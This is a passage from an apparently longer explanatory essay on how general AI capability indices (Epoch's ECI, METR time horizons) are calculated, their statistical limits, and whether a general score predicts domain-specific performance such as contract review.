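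Before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI announced that preliminary cyber results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and it stepped up the testing of its safeguards. This early warning gives some reason for optimism. Warnings in biology will probably be less clear, because evaluators can watch a model break into a simulated network but can't let one finish a novel pathogen to see whether the plan works.

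### Hazards missing from the list

A list of hazards is a kind of sampling frame, and it has the same weakness as the law firm's register. Even careful tests of every item on the list are no evidence about an item missing from it. Mythos Preview is an example. The thresholds in Anthropic's policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and according to the card, the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements.

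The example is less damning than it looks, because Anthropic had cyber tests and acted on them, even though it had no cyber threshold. Security specialists had worried about this hazard for years. A hazard that nobody has imagined is a harder case, because there is no test for it and no obvious expert to consult.

The law firm could log new contracts to catch work missing from its register. Developers can likewise monitor how people use a model, which should work for common, minor harms but works badly for rare, severe ones. To be 95% confident that an unlisted harm occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need to examine about three million conversations and find no case of it. The firm loses $70 when it finds a failure in the log, but a developer might first learn of a new hazard from a catastrophe.

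In April, Anthropic also used a cue that was not tied to a specific hazard. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour internal review before putting an early version into wide use among its own staff. Its policy similarly requires it to publish a new discussion of risk whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. An evaluator using only bounded measures could do without such cues for the listed hazards by running every test on every model. But an unlisted hazard has no test, and a sudden, large improvement over earlier models at many tasks may be the only signal that somebody should start looking for one.

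## How a general capability number is calculated

Detecting a sudden improvement at many tasks requires combining the results of many benchmarks. Simple averages are misleading because different models have been tested on different benchmarks. A weak model tested only on old, easy benchmarks might average 90%, while a much stronger one tested only on new, hard ones averages 30%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together, so that 30% on a hard benchmark can count for more than 90% on an easy one.

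### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the predicted score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The S-shaped logistic curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as models pass its difficulty.

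The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted the simplest assumption that might work, so they assumed that a benchmark score rises steadily with capability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for the model. The logistic curve is a smooth curve with this shape. The result is close to item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single exam question.

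Running the formula backwards turns a score into a distance:

α(C − D) = ln(score/(1 − score)).

If model A scores 88% and model B scores 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the right-hand side is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, for A and ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, for B. A is therefore about two units above the benchmark and B about one unit below it, so they are about three units apart.

If a harder benchmark also has a slope of 1 and its difficulty is one unit above A's ability, the formula predicts scores of σ(−1) (about 27%) for A and σ(−4) (about 2%) for B. The gap between their scores shrinks from 61 percentage points to 25, although neither model has changed. With a slope of 0.5, the predicted scores would be 38% and 12%.

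Real benchmarks differ a lot in slope. In Epoch's illustration, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating two models with ECIs near 145, but it saturates sooner. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record ECI of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the *Epoch Brief* of 11 November. By the formula, a model at that level should score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would leave much room for a better model to score higher.

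### Fitting a grid that is mostly empty

Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete grid would contain 6,802 scores, and they had 1,324, or about one in five. Their program starts with trial values for every capability, difficulty and slope, 255 numbers in all, and adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores add up to as little as possible. (A mild penalty discourages extreme values.)

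Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have none in common. Suppose a third model, E, has never taken the first benchmark in the example and scores 50% on the harder one. E's capability then equals the harder benchmark's difficulty, which puts E one unit above A and four units above B. The formula predicts that E would score about 95% on the first benchmark. The comparison between E and B depends entirely on A, the only model that took both benchmarks. If A's 27% on the harder benchmark came from a lucky run and its usual score was 12%, E would be about two units above A instead of one. Many models usually connect each pair of benchmarks, so one unrepresentative score distorts the comparison less.

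The fit is weakest for benchmarks that nearly every model fails. Scores of 1% and 2% both lie on the flat part of the curve, where a small error in the score means a large error in the distance. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

The index now covers 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how the group prepares the scores. On a benchmark where random guessing would earn 25%, Epoch rescales the scores so that 25% becomes zero and 70% becomes 60%. It also corrects for known mistakes in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. If Epoch has results for several settings of the same model, it uses the best result, because the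 index is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do.

The list of 59 includes GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Cybench, so the general number is calculated partly from tests built for bounded questions. The list is still not drawn from all possible tasks. Critics objected that no rule exists for doing that, and the ECI doesn't supply one. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and the fit then gives more weight to the more informative ones. These criteria are reasonable, but they leave a lot to chance. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without changing any questions.

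### The scale and the November revision

The scores alone don't determine the scale, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, and therefore each prediction. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale using WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C.

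In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the index but kept the formula. The original method found one best value for each capability. The new Bayesian method starts with a very broad range of possible values and uses the scores to work out how plausible each one is. Epoch publishes the average of a model's plausible values, along with a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability if the assumptions hold. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The fit produces thousands of sets of plausible values, each with a capability for every model, so two models can be compared by counting how often each ranks higher.

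The revision also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If actual scores on a benchmark typically differ from predictions by 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, the method assumes that they differ by 6 points when the predicted score is 90%. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

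The distribution that Epoch uses for noise cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces those scores with 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026), published within days of the change, objected to this step. The choice of replacement value might matter because, taken alone, a score of 99.9% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas 99% would put it 22 points above. The model's other scores will pull the estimate back towards them, but a perfect score, like Claude Mythos Preview's on Cybench, cannot show how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch limits the effect by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

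### Measuring capability in minutes

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a number in a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculates it.

METR has 228 tasks, broadly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR times software engineers on the tasks, typically over about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If two engineers need 20 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is 40.) For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Each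 AI model then attempts each task several times. The time the model takes doesn't count.

METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. Suppose a model has a = 3 and b = 0.6. Its chance of success is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when log₂(t) is 5, or t is 32 minutes. So its 50% time horizon is 32 minutes. The same curve gives it a 24% chance on a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about six and a half minutes, so the choice of probability matters a great deal to someone who needs reliable work.

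This is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch has to infer difficulty from the scores, while METR measures how long people take and uses that as a proxy. This makes a time horizon much easier to interpret than an ECI, but it restricts METR to tasks that people can be timed on and a program can grade.

The 228 tasks don't support reading the horizon as a measure of AI in general, though many people read it that way. Nguyen and Fithian mention that the *New York Times* has compared the horizon's growth to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, how long a task takes humans was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, and a study of a wide range of economically relevant tasks found the same. The Remote Labor Index results follow the same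 pattern.

METR's tasks also go up to only about 30 hours of human time. Its plot of time horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They let the effect of each doubling vary, and estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results instead of assuming that tasks of equal length are equally hard.

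Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot.

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one, so they held out a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks) at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the held-out results. Both their methods beat the best METR-style curve on all twelve measures of accuracy, at least in the central estimates. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the methods nearly agree. The re-analysis therefore changes the early part of the plot far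 more than the recent part, and they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They warn that nobody knows whether tasks longer than a day will contain another flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. So METR's figures may work better as a score for overall ability on its tasks than as a measure of how long a task an AI model can handle.

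Repeated attempts add less information than their number suggests. Models succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of the tasks they tried, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. A success curve cannot reveal this pattern. Success could fall with task length because a model makes slips at a steady rate, or because longer tasks are more likely to include a step it can't do. The difference matters to users because trying again helps with slips but not with a missing skill. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data from November, concludes that answering questions about when failures occur requires repeated runs of the same task.

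### Are the steps equal?

Both numbers rank models, but people usually also want to use them to answer questions such as whether progress is speeding up or which release was the bigger improvement. Those questions require an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has this property.

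Lewis starts with exams, where a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but isn't 50% better. Scores rank pupils by ability as long as the two are reasonably well correlated. They show how much better one pupil is only if they track ability almost perfectly, as a stopwatch does for a sprinter but a maths test doesn't for a pupil.

Epoch, by contrast, says in its FAQ that a 10-point jump on its scale should, in theory, be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150, though it warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. The original paper contains some evidence against this. Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 might be twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggested that frequent releases in between had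 made the later jump feel smaller, or that there was too little data on early models. Lewis's explanation is that the sizes of the jumps are only a product of the method.

The capability gain calculated from a rise in score depends on the shape of the curve, which the evaluator chooses. Suppose one model improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and another improves from 88% to 97%. On the logistic curve, the first gains 1 unit and the second about 1.5. If scores rose in a straight line with capability, as in the simple picture that Ho and colleagues started from, the first would have gained two and a half times as much as the second. Evaluators can't tell from the data which curve is right. In a comparison that Lewis cites from the original paper, a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% both explained about 87% of the variation in scores.

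Lewis concedes that this problem is fairly small in practice, since a different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but leave the broad picture much the same. The more serious worry is that people design benchmarks around the models they have. A new benchmark is useful if it separates current and near-future models, so those models shape its difficulty, range and subjects. Epoch's preference for unsaturated benchmarks has the same effect.

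If AI progress slowed down while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores on the latest tests could keep rising as fast as before. The slope in the ECI's formula is meant to correct for this, since a benchmark with a narrow range has a steep slope. But the correction relies on all benchmarks' curves having the same shape after being shifted and stretched, and Lewis doubts that they all do.

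The subjects that the tests cover can also change. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024, at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Part of that apparent acceleration may come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, because an accurate index could show the same pattern if progress really did accelerate and benchmark slopes happened to get steeper.

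Epoch replies that time horizons show a similar acceleration. But METR's suite also joins an older set of short tasks to a newer set of long ones, so the two measures could share a distortion. They are not independent anyway, because METR's time horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

### Minutes do not solve the problem

A time horizon has a true zero, and an hour is twice as long as half an hour. But it would be very strange if capability itself grew in proportion to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the step between them would then be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

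Lewis partly attributes the exponential growth in horizons to human completion times, which tend to multiply as a task gets harder for someone. A doctoral student might finish in an hour an exam question that would take an educated adult weeks of study, but few people would call the student hundreds of times better at maths. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a steady rate will have an exponentially growing horizon.

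The ECI and the time horizon are closely related. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be a sixteenfold increase in minutes. The same progress looks steady in ECI points and explosive in minutes, and the models' results can't establish which scale represents capability correctly.

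A model's fitted horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's short tasks, and Lewis reports that changing those failures to successes in the data lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner. This is a reason to distrust small differences in the published horizons, including differences in how models rank.

### What order is enough for

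Lewis's criticism mostly doesn't apply to the ranking of models, and Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better. The ranking is most reliable when the scores are far apart. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares GPT-6 Astra, which had an ECI of 166, with Claude Fable 5.1, which had 164. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167. A collection of benchmarks with more software in it could have put Fable 5.1 first, just as changing the weights on coding and legal drafting reversed the order of two models in the first section.

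Several practical questions require only a reasonably reliable ranking of models. A buyer who wants the strongest model within a budget doesn't need to know how far ahead it is. A government can work out how many months one country's laboratories are behind another's by looking up when the leader first reached the follower's current score, and stretching the scale wouldn't change that date. A company could also decide to run extra hazard tests on any model that sets a new record. Anthropic's rule about "significantly more capable" models, by contrast, requires some judgement of how large the difference is.

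A rule tied to a fixed score, such as an ECI of 170, also needs only the order of scores to be meaningful, provided the scale doesn't change. But Epoch refits the whole index when new data arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly without a retest, and Epoch may revisit the two anchors.

Claims that progress has doubled its pace, or that one release was a bigger leap than the last, are valid only if a one-point difference means the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another also requires a meaningful zero, which the ECI lacks. Where possible, Lewis would answer such questions with specific evidence, for example by using security incidents and insurance premiums to judge whether AI is a major cyber risk. Lewis regards economic indicators as the least bad overall summary. This position is close to the case for bounded measures, but Lewis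 reaches it from the failings of general ones.

Predicting a score on a benchmark does not require equal steps either. If someone stretched the top half of the ECI's scale and redrew every benchmark's curve to match, the ECI numbers would change but each predicted score would stay the same. Prediction does require models to be strong or weak at many things together, so that their results on some tests are evidence about their results on others.

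## Whether a general number predicts results in one domain

The law firm wants to know whether a model's ECI predicts how well it will review contracts. Firms mostly keep such results private, so researchers have instead studied whether a model's scores on some public benchmarks predict its score on another.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. AI models show the same pattern across benchmarks, and the general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in their scores.

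Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how well a general number predicts results in one domain, using a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. After Zhu dropped entries with too few scores, the snapshot had twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations. (A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times.) Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they stand in for paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (a set of computing tasks), and two tests in which an agent handles requests from a simulated user, one of them in banking. The other eight include science questions, scientific coding and instruction-following. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and Zhu's main results come from those.

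Zhu rescaled each of the twelve benchmarks to have an average of zero and a variance of one, so their total variance is 12. The first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, has a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. Replacing each configuration's twelve scores with that one number would keep about four-fifths of the variation between configurations.

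The share depends mainly on how closely the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of k benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 1/12, or 8%. Zhu's benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the actual figure. With an average correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 54% for twelve benchmarks but 63% for four, so it is risky to compare shares from studies that use different numbers of benchmarks.

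*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual figure for batteries of human tests at 40–60%. It also distinguishes the well-established statistical pattern from the much more doubtful idea that a single capacity causes it. Models' scores could rise and fall together because the models learned from much the same text, or because newer models are better at everything. A forecaster can use the pattern without knowing its cause, but should worry about whether the cause will last.

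### Two tests with opposite results

Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others don't, and fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the data. Even random numbers produce some components that look larger than others, so one test compared the variance of each component with what random data of the same shape would produce. The first component had a variance of 9.53, far above the random-data cutoff of 1.79. The second had a variance of 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57. By this rule the benchmarks have one dimension, and the economic ones form no factor of their own. The result was the same after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

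Zhu then forced the analysis to produce three factors anyway. All four economic benchmarks leaned most heavily on the same one. But a test of broad factual knowledge had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than either of the simulated-user tests (0.54 and 0.50), so it would be generous to call the factor economic. (A loading shows how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor.)

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. One prediction used their plain average, which is a simple general capability number, and the other used three factors extracted from them. Zhu fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the configurations and checked it on the rest.

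The plain average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Zhu's main result is that the three factors reduced average squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The typical error fell from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.43. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but for the fourth the interval included zero.

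These results are compatible because one test requires a much larger effect than the other. To count as a separate dimension, the second component had to explain about 13% of the total variance (1.57 out of 12), and it explained about 8%. A dimension that small is hard to tell from noise in a sample of 96, but it can still improve predictions slightly. Similarly, one clothing size captures most of the variation in people's measurements, but a tailor can guess a customer's sleeve length better from height and waist than from size alone.

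The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The gain therefore suggests that the whole set of benchmarks contains somewhat more information than one number can, and it is not evidence that economic tests are special.

The improvement depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients, and a similar linear method gave almost the same result. With two tree-based methods, which sort the models into groups by thresholds and predict an average for each group, the single average had the lower squared error, by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more weight, because the trees predicted worse than the linear methods even from the single average, and 96 configurations are few for a method that keeps splitting its data. But Zhu's plan had not named a method,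 and it would be unwise to rely heavily on a result whose direction depends on that choice.

Zhu's test also makes prediction easier than it would be in a new domain. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench, the eleven predictors still included a harder set of tasks from the same family and the other economic benchmarks. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been closer to the law firm's position, but Zhu did not do this.

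A more sophisticated general number does not necessarily predict better. The first factor alone explained only 11% of the variation in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine that factor's direction, which may explain the low figure.

### Newer models are better at everything

Release date could create a general factor in AI the way age links children's height and vocabulary. Older children are taller and know more words, so height and vocabulary correlate, but among children of the same age the correlation mostly disappears. If release date explained half the variation in scores on every benchmark and nothing else connected them, any two benchmarks would correlate at 0.5, and the first principal component of twelve benchmarks would explain 54% of the variance.

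Release date explains about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (The 74.5% differs from the 79.4% above because it leaves out variation specific to one benchmark.) The drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance. It is also very uncertain, with an interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

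Newer models really are better, but release date does little to help someone choose among models that came out in the same few months. Zhu's 77% comes from configurations of widely differing strength, and the same prediction error would explain a smaller share of the variation among models closer in strength. The single average leaves a squared error of about 0.225, against a total variance of 1. If the standard deviation among current models is half that of the full set, their variance is 0.25, and an error of the same size leaves only 10% of the variation explained. If it is 70% of the full set's, 54% is explained. These figures are illustrations, not results from Zhu's paper, but they show why a general number that predicts well on a leaderboard may be much less useful for choosing between two leading models.

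Krakauer found a similar figure for the trend in a smaller study of five benchmarks and 19 models. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and for 77% after Krakauer removed the trend with release date.

Krakauer also thinks that the general factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. If this decline continued, a general number would become a worse predictor of results in a single domain. But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer grants is too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer added models to a pool one by one, the share stayed above 90%.

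Some of Krakauer's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks, found that the remainders correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average, and read this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But subtracting a common component produces negative correlations anyway. If five scores contribute equally to an average and that average is subtracted from each, the remainders must sum to zero, and their average correlation will be about −0.25. The grouping Krakauer found, in which competition mathematics goes with hard science questions and simple arithmetic goes with coding, is more interesting than the negative correlations. Zhu's later data, with more models and more varied benchmarks, show little sign that the general factor has collapsed.

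### Model size and the top of the ranking

The other obvious cause of a general factor is size, since larger models tend to be better at most things. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the model's size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share, and Kearns concludes that this factor is largely a proxy for size.

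The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, no factor dominates, and the two largest carry 41% and 36%. Kearns also ran a version without size that only rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, and its two largest factors carried 41% and 37%. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size added little.

Kearns's prediction test was harder than Zhu's. Kearns hid one task, fitted each method on the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from scores on the other 18 tasks were much better, with an error of 1.47 for an existing method and 1.16 for Kearns's own, though the difference between those two could easily be chance. Zhu similarly found that adding facts about the models themselves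 to the three factors didn't improve predictions further. Knowing a model's size seems to help little when its scores on many other tests are already available.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models from the leaderboard Kearns used, but they analyzed answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose strongly and reliably with model size, while most of the separate factors barely changed. The main exception was the factor for a knowledge test, which also rose.

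In Hardy and colleagues' data, models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on an instruction-following factor but lower on a factor for "soft reasoning", a kind of informal multi-step inference. A general score raised partly by instruction-following could therefore mislead a buyer who needs soft reasoning.

They also re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, after controlling for features such as who had submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. A general number may therefore be good enough to rule out weak models, but it is a poor way to choose the best model from a shortlist.

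### Tests of physical understanding

A general number might still fail to predict results in a domain very different from exams and coding. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects scores for 51 models on twelve benchmarks that developers use for robotics. The questions ask, for example, where in a photograph a robot could put down an object, or how a room in a video is laid out.

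These physical benchmarks correlate less with each other than Zhu's do, with an average correlation of 0.49, and their first component accounts for 55.2% of the variance. Navasardyan and Davtyan compared that component with models' results on nine general benchmarks, including tests of document reading and scientific knowledge, and found a rank correlation of 0.95. When they removed the effect of general capability from each physical benchmark's scores, the average correlation halved, to 0.25.

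A general number predicts a model's overall standing on this set of tests very well, but its result on any one test much less well. Two benchmarks that test whether models can point to the right spot in a picture still had a correlation of 0.80 after adjusting for general capability, so they share a skill that general capability doesn't explain. Two others, one about videos of rooms and one about comparing several images, had no correlation in the raw scores but a correlation of −0.36 after the adjustment, meaning that among models of equal general capability, those that were better with the videos tended to be worse with the images.

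Specialised training can also make a general number a poor predictor of results in one domain. A Tencent model built for robotics, with only 4 billion parameters, ranked sixth out of 51 on a shortened version of the suite, ahead of far larger general models. None of the twelve benchmarks measures whether a robot completes a task, so the 0.95 is evidence about answering questions on the physical world, which is safer and easier than acting in it.

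A small change in how a task is presented can matter more than the model's general capability. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh report a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). They also gave ten models tests adapted from clinical psychology, and say that the scores correlate with general capability but also measure something beyond it. In one test, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.99 when it also had a text description. The law firm's scanned pages could lower a model's score in the same way.

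### Occupational tests against general ones

The comparison that matters most for bounded measures is between a test built for an occupation and a benchmark of general capability. Wan and colleagues used each to predict how ten models would rank on GDPval's tasks for that occupation. The occupational tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with the GDPval results. They beat or tied with the general benchmarks in most comparisons, and seven of the nine results were statistically significant.

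This weakly supports testing for the job. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.91, so the finding depends on averaging over many occupations. Wan and colleagues also compared the occupational tests with individual general benchmarks, each of which has its own quirks. An average of many benchmarks, like the one that explained 77% of the variation in Zhu's study, would probably have been a stronger baseline.

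### The same dispute about people

Personnel psychologists have argued about this choice for half a century. In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), the Harvard psychologist David McClelland urged employers to stop relying on intelligence tests and to test the work itself. He gave the example of using a driving test to find out whether someone can drive. He thought that intelligence scores had only a weak proven link with success at work, and that social background explained much of that link, because people from well-off families tend to score higher and get better jobs.

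Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave the best-known reply. Earlier researchers had found that a test could predict performance in one firm and fail in the next, and had concluded that every job needed its own study. Schmidt and Hunter showed that much of this variation was chance, because most studies covered too few employees. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), they pooled 85 years of research and put the average correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. It ranged from 0.23 in the simplest jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Work samples, which most resemble McClelland's driving test, reached 0.54, and combining them with a test of general mental ability gave 0.63.

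Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens lowered these estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Researchers can observe job performance only among people employers hired. If employers turned away the low scorers, the scores of those hired vary less, and the correlation looks too small. Schmidt and Hunter had corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that the correction was far too large for the many studies that tested existing staff. Their revised correlations were 0.31 for general ability, 0.33 for work samples, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.42 for structured interviews. General ability therefore explains about 10% of the variation in performance, compared with 26% under Schmidt and Hunter's estimate, and several job-specific methods predict performance better.

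The human studies compared test scores with job performance, usually as rated by supervisors, while Zhu compared tests with other tests. Zhu's 77% is therefore not comparable to these numbers and doesn't show that general capability predicts far better in AI than in people.

### Combining a general number with a small local test

Schmidt and Hunter's figure of 0.63 for two measures together suggests that an evaluator needn't choose between them. Suppose the law firm tries a model on 25 contracts and it succeeds on 15. The success rate is 0.60, and its standard error is

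√(0.6 × 0.4/25) = 0.098.

Suppose also that the model's general number predicts a success rate of 0.75 on this kind of work, with a standard error of 0.10. The figures are invented, but the standard error is plausible. Zhu's plain average was off by 0.47 standard deviations, so if success rates on contract reviews have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, a similar error would be about 9.5 points.

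The standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by one divided by its squared standard error. That gives the local test a weight of 104 and the prediction a weight of 100:

combined rate = (104 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.75)/204 = 0.67

combined standard error = 1/√204 = 0.07.

The firm would need 45 to 50 contracts to get a standard error of 0.07 from a local test alone. The general number has therefore reduced the standard error as much as marking another 20 to 25 contracts, which would cost the firm $400 to $500 at $20 each. It is equivalent to roughly the same number of contracts however large the local test is, so it helps a firm with 25 results a great deal but makes almost no difference to one with 400, whose standard error would fall only from 0.0245 to 0.0238.

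The arithmetic assumes that the 25 contracts are a random sample of the firm's work and that the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped. For the errors to be independent, the firm can't use the same 25 contracts to work out how the general number relates to contract reviews.

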